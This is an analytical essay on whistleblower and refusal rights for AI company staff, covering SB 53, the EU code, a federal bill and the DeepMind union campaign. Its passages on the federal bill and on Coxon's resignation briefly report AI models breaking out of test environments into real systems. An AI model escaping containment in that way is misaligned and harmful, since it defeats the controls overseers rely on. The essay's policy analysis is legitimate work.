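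The European Union's AI Act has safety requirements for companies that train a model with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and deploy it in the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a code of practice that sets out how to comply. Meta declined, so it has to show in some other way that it complies. The signatories' commitments date from August 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcement a year later.

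| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who has the duty | The developer | The developer | The developer |
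| Who has protection for reporting | Employees | Employees and contractors, under the state's general law | At least employees whose contracts fall under EU law |

The European code covers the working conditions of safety staff more fully than SB 53 does. Companies that sign it must let employees challenge decisions about risk, keep risk managers independent, and give those managers incentives to estimate risks correctly. A professional duty of honesty would require a risk assessor to resist the kind of pressure that Karnofsky felt at Anthropic, whereas the code requires the company to reduce that pressure. This is one of the better arguments for binding the company, since the company can change who pays the assessor's bonus and what it is for.

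Signatories also promise not to retaliate against anyone who has reasonable grounds for reporting serious risks to the authorities. Kodama and Chen expected the EU's whistleblowing directive to add enforceable protection from August 2026.

### Whether the engineer can refuse

The engineer in version 1 wants to go beyond reporting by refusing to approve a release while a required evaluation is unfinished. She would probably lose in New Jersey, but in California, SB 53 may be the statute she needs.

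Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code also protects people who refuse, under subsection (c). Smith (2026), who writes plain-English explanations of California's labor laws, describes the section as protecting an employee who reports conduct she reasonably believes is illegal "or who refuses to do something illegal". If breaching the framework violates SB 53, and approving the release would breach the framework, subsection (c) ought to protect an employee who refuses to approve it. This is an inference from reading the two statutes together, without a court decision to support it. Kodama and Chen explain to staff how they can report a breach of SB 53, but they don't discuss refusing to take part in one.

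Her lawyer would first have to show that her employer is a large frontier developer and that the framework it published under SB 53 required the missing evaluation. If the framework left such decisions to a company officer's judgement, as Anthropic's voluntary policy largely does, and the officer had ruled the test unnecessary, the engineer would struggle to show a breach. She would have a much stronger case if the framework named the test and required it before every release.

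The company might then claim that an executive had dropped the test from the framework the day before the release. Since SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a material change, the company's lawyers could argue that the release was lawful. The engineer could reply that the company has to comply with the framework on its website, and that an unpublished edit does not count. The statute does not settle the point, but her reading fits its purpose better, because the other reading would let the company excuse almost any breach by editing a file.

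The company could also object that SB 53 binds developers, so an engineer can't violate it, but this argument looks weak. Section 1102.5 depends on whether she refused to take part in something unlawful, and an employee can take part in her employer's offence. The Californian who refused to join an illegal price-fixing scheme was able to sue even though the scheme was his employer's. Approving a release is an important step towards making it, but an engineer who refused all further work on the model, including fixing unrelated bugs, would have more trouble connecting her refusal to the breach.

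The most worrying possibility for her is that the law may protect her refusal only if she is right. As Smith describes the law, a reasonable belief is enough to protect someone who reports, but someone who refuses must be refusing "something illegal". If the courts apply that difference strictly, an engineer who honestly misread an ambiguous framework would be protected for telling the Attorney General about the missing test but not for declining to sign. New Jersey's whistleblower statute, by contrast, protects a refusal based on a reasonable belief.

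She can reduce the risk by reporting the breach before she refuses. If the company then dismisses her, she can argue that her report was a contributing factor, as long as she had reasonable cause for her belief. The company would reply that it dismissed her for not doing her job. It would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, which may be difficult if her report and her refusal came on the same afternoon and concerned the same test.

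SB 53 might also help her under the public-policy exception, because California's courts require the policy to come from a source such as a statute.

In the other two versions, the law protects her less. In version 2, the company has met its framework, so she has no unlawful act to refuse, even though she still thinks the release is wrong. As a covered employee, she would be protected for reporting a catastrophic danger, but not for withholding her signature. In version 3, the framework calls for the hazardous material she won't write, and her refusal might help put the company in breach. Section 1102.5 would protect her only if writing the material were itself illegal.

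Even in version 1, the Californian rule differs from a professional duty because it may allow her to refuse but doesn't require her to. If she signs, the Attorney General can fine the company, but she has broken no duty under SB 53. The colleague who would replace her has the same choice, so the manager may still find someone willing to sign. The law makes that signature more expensive for the company, though perhaps not enough to deter it.

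### What Congress might put in its place

The engineer's argument in version 1 relies on a state law that the federal government might override. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

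Congress can block state laws that bind AI developers. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report critical incidents. It would also suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

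The draft's proposed penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, are much heavier than those in California's SB 53. If a company released a model without a required test and took 60 days to complete the test, it could owe $60 million for that single violation under the draft and no more than $1 million under SB 53. Under the draft, delaying the release until the test was done might well cost the company less than the penalty.

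The draft's sponsors later split it into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors introduced on 23 July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan began to rework the bill after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Under the changes, the bill would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not signed on to them.

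The engineer's protection would depend largely on whether a federal law required companies to "comply with" their frameworks. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal as well as state statutes, so if Congress imposed that requirement, she could make the same argument as under SB 53. If Congress instead overrode SB 53 and required companies only to publish a plan, they could ignore the plan without breaking the law, and she could again cite only her employer's promise.

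A voluntary agreement would leave an objecting engineer in the same position. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord creates no legal duties, so a company could cancel its audit without violating a statute. An engineer who refused to help cancel it could not point to an unlawful act unless the company also misled the public about its precautions.

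The accord and the congressional drafts both depend on outside auditors, and professional duties may suit auditors better than engineers. An auditor's job is to give an honest opinion that other people can rely on, which is why accountants who audit company finances already have codes and licences. A state could require AI auditors to register, but a list of names and qualifications would not create professional duties. That would also take standards for independence and honesty, and somebody with the power to remove auditors who broke them. If the law required companies to use registered auditors, an auditor who lost her registration could not keep auditing them by moving to a competitor.

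### The federal whistleblower bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May, with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide when they report security lapses that might let somebody steal advanced AI, AI-related violations of federal law, or any failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, the US Attorney General, a member of Congress or someone at the company with authority to deal with the problem.

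The federal bill's "substantial and specific" danger is a lower bar than California's catastrophic risk. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government would have had any protection. Under SB 53 she would have needed to foresee mass casualties or $1 billion of damage, while the federal bill would have let her report the danger without predicting harm on that scale.

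An employee who proved retaliation would get her job back with her seniority intact, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation including her legal costs. She would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could usually seek a jury trial in federal court if she had no final decision after 180 days. Her employer could not make her give up these rights in a contract or force the dispute into private arbitration.

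The bill was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried to pass it in late September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. But Congress had not agreed on the defence bill by mid-November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. If the whistleblower bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

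The bill's supporters have found several weaknesses in it. In their analysis of the bill, also titled *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object to the words about failing to respond appropriately, because an employer could point to almost any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the employee had no right to protection. This would especially hurt the engineer in version 2, who would have to show that the framework itself was an inadequate response to the danger.

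The bill's financial protection is also weak. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An engineer who earned $300,000 a year and waited a year for her job back would receive $600,000 in double back pay, less than a third of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover equity explicitly and to protect employees' visas, since a foreign engineer who loses her job may have to leave the country.

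It is hard to prove why a company dismissed someone, even with a favourable burden of proof. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI denied any connection and accused her of discrimination, which she denies, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation whenever an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can show otherwise.

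The proposed amendment would also protect people who evaluate a company's models from outside, by covering anyone with access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. Without it, a researcher at an independent testing organisation might discover that a developer had reported only its favourable results. If she worked there under a partnership and had no contract with the developer, the bill would not protect her against the developer. Any scheme that gave auditors a professional duty to report would need similar protection, because a developer can threaten to end its work with the organisation that employs them.

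Gitau and colleagues would fine companies up to 1% of their worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, that is $50 million, or 5,000 times California's maximum. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime for the managers involved, because they think deterrence is weaker if only a rich company is responsible. This counts against binding the company alone, since shareholders pay the fine while the executive who ordered the dismissal may keep his job and bonus. If the same is true of skipped safety tests, a law that binds companies should probably also bind the executives who approve releases.

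The bill's largest gap for the engineer in version 1 is the lack of a clause on refusal. It protects people who provide information or assist an official investigation, but not someone who only declines to sign a release. It might not protect her for reporting the missing test either, because a breach of SB 53 violates state law and the bill lists only violations of federal law. She would instead have to show that the company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger.

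Gitau and colleagues propose amendments on both points. Employees could report violations of state AI laws, and could refuse any order they reasonably believed would require them to violate federal law or a state AI law. Many federal civil servants already have a similar right to refuse. If California's courts insist that the engineer be right, the amendment would be safer for her than California's rule, because it would still protect her if she made an honest and reasonable mistake about the framework. It would not protect her in version 2, where she believes a lawful release is wrong.

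## The case for a right to refuse without a professional code

An engineer who refuses lawful work because she thinks it is wrong cannot rely on California's laws, and a professional code would help her only if it forbade that work. Some AI staff therefore want a right to decline work even if no code, law or safety framework forbids it. Each person would decide whether to use the right, and a colleague who felt differently could do the work instead.

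Mark Wicclair's argument about doctors supports a right to refuse even without a professional code, because an employer can respect what a belief means to someone without sharing it. AI staff can also point out that they often can't foresee how their employer will use their work. Someone who joins a laboratory to build a general-purpose model may learn years later that an army is one of its customers.

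### The campaign at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind's London office are seeking a right of refusal through a trade union. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal, Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. The agreement rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control", according to a BBC report quoted by Dennis (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit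 Over Military AI*. Critics doubt that anyone could enforce those limits.

In early May, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and another union, Unite, asked management to recognise them as negotiators for the staff, and gave Google ten working days to reply. The staff behind the request wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the promise about weapons and surveillance, and create an independent ethics oversight body. They also wanted "the individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds", in the CWU's words, quoted by the defence news site Space War. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal* adds that the CWU's technology branch asked for stronger protection for whistleblowers.

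The demand for a right to refuse is broad, because an employee would not have to show that a project was illegal or even that most of her colleagues disliked it. The ethics body could judge a contract for the whole company, and an individual could still opt out of work it had approved. But the union has not said publicly who would sit on the body or whether it could stop a contract.

The CWU polled its own members at DeepMind, and 98% of them backed the request for recognition. Several headlines misleadingly announced that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise. Nobody had balloted the whole workforce, and Google told Nolan that "there has been no vote to unionize". The 98% could be a small part of the office, for example 98 people if the CWU had 100 members among 1,000 staff.

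A ballot of all staff can produce a very different result. In November 2026, UK staff at Rockstar Games, which makes *Grand Theft Auto*, voted 75.3% against union recognition on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Rockstar had dismissed 31 of the union's members a year earlier, so fear may have influenced the result.

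Google declined the request on 19 May but offered to meet the unions through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (Muvija M, 2026) quotes the company as valuing the "constructive and direct dialogue" it already had with employees. tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu* reports that Google also told staff by email that the talks could lead to a vote of all eligible employees within months, and that joining a union would not affect how it treated them. The CWU welcomed the offer and, in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), repeated the demand, now calling it a "right of moral refusal".

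The talks produced no agreement. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that settles disputes over union recognition, and asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google's spokesman replied that the company had acted in good faith throughout and had listened both to staff who opposed a union and to those who wanted one.

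The vote had not yet taken place when Steinhorn (2026) published interviews with two of the organisers in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December. She says the union would represent 1,200 staff, while the WIRED report put the number at about 1,000. The organisers hoped that more than half would vote. The unions now need only a simple majority of those who vote (Nwaneke, 2026, *Employment Rights Act 2025*), so if 601 of the 1,200 voted, 301 votes would be enough. Applications can also fail after a long wait. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and the Central Arbitration Committee rejected the application more than a year later (*Recognition Decision*, 2026).

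### What a union could negotiate

According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's management argues that staff may negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. That seems broadly right about what the law can force Google to discuss, but Google could agree to discuss more.

A voluntary agreement between a union and an employer can cover matters including the terms of employment, the allocation of work and discipline, according to *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Lewis Silkin. A right of moral refusal fits under those headings, since it concerns who does a piece of work and whether the employer can punish someone for declining it.

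If the employer refuses to recognise a union and the committee orders it to, the order covers only limited purposes. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, from an earlier campaign, asked for bargaining on "Pay, hours & holidays". LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that the unions named the same three subjects in their request at DeepMind. Moral refusal does not obviously belong to any of them, so the unions could win the ballot and still have no legal means of making Google discuss it. Even on pay, Google would have to negotiate but not agree. The ethics body is probably further out of reach, because LBC understood that business strategy and corporate governance fall outside collective bargaining.

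Recognition could still help the campaign indirectly, because Google might agree to discuss refusal rather than face a strike. Workers have had more legal protection from punishment for striking since 30 October 2026, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *The UK Employment Rights Act* (2026). Staff told Steinhorn that DeepMind would find its researchers hard to replace and worries about losing them. They also wanted to organise soon, before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable.

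An employee can already ask her manager for different work. The manager may agree as a favour but refuse the next person who asks, or may hold the request against her when deciding promotions. Google told the BBC that staff can raise ethical concerns through "dedicated channels" without retaliation, but that promise might not protect someone who declines the work.

A collective agreement could give everyone the same procedure and protection. British collective agreements are usually binding "in honour only", so the union could not normally sue Google for breaking one. But Lewis Silkin explains that some terms can become part of each employee's contract, and employees can enforce those themselves. Google deleted its promise about weapons without asking its staff. If a right to refuse were in their contracts, Google would generally need their consent to remove it.

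A recognised union can also demand information it needs for bargaining. That might help staff learn what a project is for before they decide whether to refuse, although Google would probably withhold details of classified contracts.

The agreement would cover only the staff the union represents. DeepMind has about a dozen offices in Europe and North America, so managers could respond to refusals in London by moving the work to California. The organisers hope UK staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy their campaign, but most of those companies' employees would still lack the right.

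### Planning around refusals

Managers might reasonably object that they cannot plan a project if anyone may drop out for reasons that nobody else has to share. How serious this problem is depends mainly on how likely staff are to refuse. Suppose a project needs eight of a team's ten engineers. If each engineer independently has a 10% chance of refusing, there is about a 7% chance that at least three will refuse and leave the project short of staff. If each has a 30% chance of refusing, the chance of a shortage rises to about 62%.

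An employer could cope with occasional refusals by asking staff about their objections before assigning them to a project and requiring notice from anyone who later changes her mind. Managers already plan for illness and resignations, and when an engineer resigns they lose her other work as well. Frequent refusals are harder to manage. Many may also come at once, because colleagues read the same news about a war, and a right meant for individuals could then have the effect of a strike. A supporter of the right could answer that a company should know if a third of its engineers find a project abhorrent, but knowing this doesn't help a manager deliver the project she has promised.

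It is also hard to say where a project begins and ends. DeepMind's engineers improve Gemini for all its customers, including the military. If working on Gemini counts as contributing to military projects, an objector could refuse most of her job. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* describes staff considering "research strikes", in which they would abstain from work likely to improve Gemini significantly. A workable right would probably have to be narrower, covering only tasks done for a particular customer or use, such as adapting a model for a targeting system.

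A narrow right to refuse would have done little for Sofia Liguori, the campaign's best-known supporter, who resigned from DeepMind in October. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* describes her job as helping electricity grids route power more efficiently, so she had no military task to decline. She objected to working for a company with any military contracts. Only a change in company policy could have satisfied her, which may be why the staff asked for more than a right to refuse.

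### Why objectors might not just leave

Liguori's resignation suggests another objection, that people who dislike their employer's work can find another employer. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, also resigned because he thought Google's oversight was inadequate for military and classified work. Cameron Chell, who runs a drone company, told Dennis that Google's staff "can afford to have whatever position they want" because AI work pays them so well.

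This is a fair point about well-paid engineers with savings, who can resign more easily than most workers. It is weaker for someone whose visa or unvested shares depend on the job. Leaving Google may not take her away from military work either, since OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have signed similar deals with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused, but it cannot hire everyone who objects.

The objection is also stronger against new recruits than against people who joined before February 2025, when Google still promised not to build AI for weapons. One employee told WIRED that when they joined, "we really made a big deal about the principles, the red lines". Someone who accepted a job on those terms has a better claim to keep it without doing military work than someone who joined after the Pentagon deal. An employer could recognise this difference by letting staff decline any kind of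 work it introduced after hiring them, though this would not protect a recent recruit whose views had changed.

Resignations may harm the company's judgement too. If everyone with doubts leaves, only the people least likely to raise a concern will remain. Those who leave may not be free to raise one from outside. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's contract barred researchers for life from sharing negative opinions about the company, and that DeepMind was considering amending the clause after Liguori made it public.

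### Moral refusal and the release of a model

A right to refuse designed for military work may not suit safety decisions. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, emphasises that Liguori left over existing military contracts, not fears of an AI apocalypse. An engineer who won't work on weapons may mainly want to avoid taking part in killing, and reassignment achieves that. But someone who won't approve a release may believe the model is dangerous to everyone, and reassignment doesn't address that concern because the model will be just as dangerous if a colleague approves it.

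The engineer in version 2, whose company has complied with its safety framework, is in this position. A duty based on the framework would not help her, but with a right of moral refusal she could withhold her signature and keep her job. She wouldn't have to prove that a threshold had been crossed or that the release would cause mass casualties. The right would need careful wording, because DeepMind's staff asked to refuse "projects" and she wants to refuse a single decision on a project she may otherwise support.

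Her refusal could make the company less careful if her manager found someone else to sign. The executives deciding on the release might never hear why she refused, and over time the job of approving models would pass to people with the fewest doubts. The company could guard against this by recording her reasons and showing them to those executives. Without a right to refuse, she might sign to keep her job, and then the executives wouldn't hear her doubts either.

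In version 3, the right would also cover an engineer who won't write hazardous material for a weapons evaluation. If only two people at the company could write it and each independently had a 30% chance of refusing, there would be a 9% chance that both refused. An employer could reduce that risk by hiring only people who had agreed in advance to do such work for that job. It could also exclude required safety tests from the right, but that would force some people to choose between their conscience and their job, which the right is supposed to prevent.

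In version 1, where a required evaluation is unfinished, the right would let the engineer refuse without having to win an argument about what the framework means. But neither she nor any colleague would breach a duty by signing. Suppose five people could each approve the release, and the right raises each person's chance of refusing from 30% to 50%. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse rises from about 0.2% to about 3%. The right would spare some of them from signing against their conscience, but the manager would still find someone to sign about 97% of the time.

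## Whether codes and refusals change what developers do

Supporters of a professional code assume that it would change how developers behave, and supporters of protection for objectors assume that fear keeps some objectors quiet and that it would help if they spoke up. Researchers have tested small parts of these claims with an experiment, surveys and interviews, and a few AI researchers have tested them in practice, to their own detriment.

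### Showing developers a code

The most direct experiment found that a code of ethics had no observed effect on developers' decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. They recruited 63 software engineering students, who earned extra credit, and paid a research firm to find 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience.

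Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios, many adapted from questions that programmers had posted online, by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any scenario, among either students or professionals.

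The scenario closest to a safety evaluation came from the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars reduced their pollution only when it detected an official test. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics would have written such software, as would 21 of the 56 who didn't see it. Knowing about the scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned Volkswagen would have written the software, while 12 of the other 44 would. But students who follow that sort of news may already have been more careful.

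The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. By a standard calculation, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect in a single scenario only if the code changed the answers of about 27 in every 100 professionals. The effect had to be even larger because they corrected for testing 11 scenarios. The result is therefore some evidence that reading a code doesn't triple the rate of refusal, which was the possible effect of a shared code used in the arithmetic in the case for binding staff. But reading one might still change the behaviour of one developer in ten.

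It also provides very little evidence about an enforceable code. Participants faced no consequences for either ignoring or following the ACM code. They had no colleagues with the same duty and no manager looking for a replacement, so the questionnaire could not test the main argument for a professional code. The ACM code is also very general. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) cites research showing that such codes often give developers little guidance they can act on. A rule against approving a release while a required test is unfinished would leave developers less to interpret.

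Evidence from other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect. They based their own study's design on one of those two, an experiment with business students. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several more studies to support the view that guidelines alone do not change professionals' decisions. Nobody seems to have directly replicated McNamara and colleagues' study with software developers, though a larger replication would cost little.

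Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. All six called ethics useful, but none thought their development practices took it into account. The one who worked on a medical system said regulation was so strict that the team met the requirements as a matter of course, and so thought about ethics "even less". This is only one person's account, but it suggests that an enforceable rule can change people's work without changing their moral views. It supports regulating companies at least as much as disciplining individuals, because the team was meeting requirements for its product.

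### What developers object to and what stops them

Developers may also worry about things that a safety framework does not cover. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2023 study led by David Widder, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper. The software engineers in that study were typically more concerned about how other people would use a technology than about its design. They had limited influence over its use and often lacked the power to fix the problems they saw.

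This fits the campaign at Google DeepMind, where staff object to military customers, better than it fits the engineer with an unfinished evaluation. A duty to complete safety tests would not help someone who objects to the customer. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) treats whether to build a tool at all as a matter of business ethics, to be settled above the development team. That division of labour is reasonable if someone at that level actually considers the question, but otherwise nobody decides on the engineers' concern.

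According to McNamara and colleagues, Volkswagen's engineers told management they objected to the design itself, but didn't go to the authorities. The emissions scandal had cost the company $30 billion by 2017, and researchers estimated that the excess pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States. A duty to report outside the company might have mattered more here than a duty to object, since the engineers had already objected.

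BCS's 2023 survey gives some idea of how employers respond to concerns. BCS published no response rate, but the 1,304 replies amount to less than 2% of its members worldwide, so the rate among UK members was probably low too. People who had experienced a conflict at work may have been more likely to answer.

In BCS's report, 19% of members said they had faced an ethical challenge and 12% were unsure. BCS adds the two figures together to claim that about a third face one each year. Among those who described their employer's response, 41% had received no support and 35% had received only informal support, such as a talk with a manager. One wrote that the message was "received, understood....and ignored". Being ignored therefore seems more common than being punished, and protection against retaliation does not prevent it.

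Some people set their concerns aside before they take the job. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. When respondents ranked six listed considerations by how much they mattered in a job, pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. The researchers recruited through university departments, professors and online student forums, so they can't calculate a response rate, and they acknowledge that their 129 complete and partial responses are too few to represent such students.

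Many respondents had applied to companies whose conduct worried them. After the researchers showed them examples of that conduct, only 55% said they were less likely to apply. A common justification was that the company would hire someone else. A shared code is supposed to counter that reasoning, so this finding gives some support to the argument for professional duties. But respondents also mentioned pay, a poor job market and the prestige of a famous employer, which a code would not change.

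The students' views of one another might also matter, because people may be more willing to refuse if they expect others to do the same. About 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that violated people's privacy, but only 1% thought that strong concern represented the view of their field. Abdalla and colleagues take gaps like this as a sign that students underestimate how much their peers care. That doesn't quite follow, because a student who knew that a fifth of her peers were strongly concerned would still be right to think that most were not. Asking students what percentage of their colleagues they expect to refuse a particular task would be more useful.

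### Kokotajlo's refusal and the letter that followed

The clearest example of a refusal that changed an AI company's conduct is Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal in 2024 to promise never to criticise OpenAI, which did not involve building a model. He risked losing equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, describes what happened next.

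He disclosed his refusal on the online forum LessWrong on 11 May. On 17 May the news site Vox cited his disclosure in an investigation of the exit agreements. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then promised to drop the clause from its standard exit agreements, and released former employees from it unless the clause also bound the company.

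The speed and content of OpenAI's response suggest that publicity almost certainly caused it, though Vox's reporting deserves part of the credit. Over 500 people may have signed similar agreements, which forbade them even to mention the terms. Kokotajlo could speak about the agreement because he hadn't signed it. His refusal therefore worked much like a whistleblower's report, by making information public, and OpenAI could not undo that by finding someone else to sign.

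On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise them, to create anonymous reporting channels, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who shared confidential information about risks.

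Any effect of the letter is much harder to show. OpenAI had already promised to drop its exit clause, and Anthropic later said it had been removing similar terms since 1 June. OpenAI responded to the letter by defending its safety record and citing an anonymous hotline it had opened in April. Google did not respond to journalists.

AIWI believes the wider episode influenced both California's SB 53 and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The link to SB 53 is documented, since an expert report that informed the bill referred to the letter's demands. But SB 53 also built on an earlier bill that already had whistleblower provisions, so California might well have adopted some protection without the letter. Signing the letter didn't ruin every signatory's career. Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind when he signed, still leads a research team there.

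### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears*, he also urged other researchers to "call for different conditions".

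Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he first took his concerns to his bosses and considered moving to a safety role, but decided that even safety work at Anthropic would make him complicit in the race. He had been there for four months, and his shares would have begun to vest after six.

Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon also told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that competition would force it to cut corners later. A professional duty to follow Anthropic's safety framework would therefore have given him nothing to refuse, and a right to decline particular tasks would probably not have satisfied him either.

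Coxon's resignation did lead other people to speak. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's city council, invited Coxon to testify on 5 October, while the council was considering a package of AI bills (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). The bills would protect whistleblowers and create a city-run "kill switch" for AI (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*).

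Larger claims about Coxon's influence are doubtful. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits his resignation with uniting three senators with opposing views of AI behind one bill. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed Coxon's warning and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, but he had called for regulation before. news.at's *KI-Experte wiederholt Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slower pace, with support from Altman and Elon Musk, but does not connect this to Coxon.

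All of this came after a summer in which both companies admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, so politicians and executives had reasons to act even without Coxon's resignation. His posts may have made them act sooner, but nothing so far shows that either company changed its research because he left.

### A pledge to stop work together

A resignation removes one researcher, whom the company can replace. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a way for researchers to stop making models more capable together, without anyone having to go first. Each would promise to stop for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every leading laboratory made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or keep coming to work but do only safety research. The paper leaves both numbers open and suggests surveying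 researchers to find terms they would accept.

A website would collect the real names of researchers who pledged to stop work if enough others did the same, and would verify their employers. It would publish the number of pledges at each laboratory without naming the laboratories, and would reveal who had signed only once enough researchers had pledged. Because nobody would have to stop before then, the pledge resembles a professional code as Michael Davis describes it, but it would bind only people who chose to sign, and for a limited time.

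The condition is hard to meet because the pledge takes effect only if all seven laboratories on the proposal's provisional list, including two in China, reach *N*. If each independently had a 90% chance of reaching *N*, the chance that all seven would do so is about 48%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be less than 1%. Leaving out the Chinese laboratories would make success more likely, but some researchers might then refuse to sign because they didn't want to stop while competitors in China continued.

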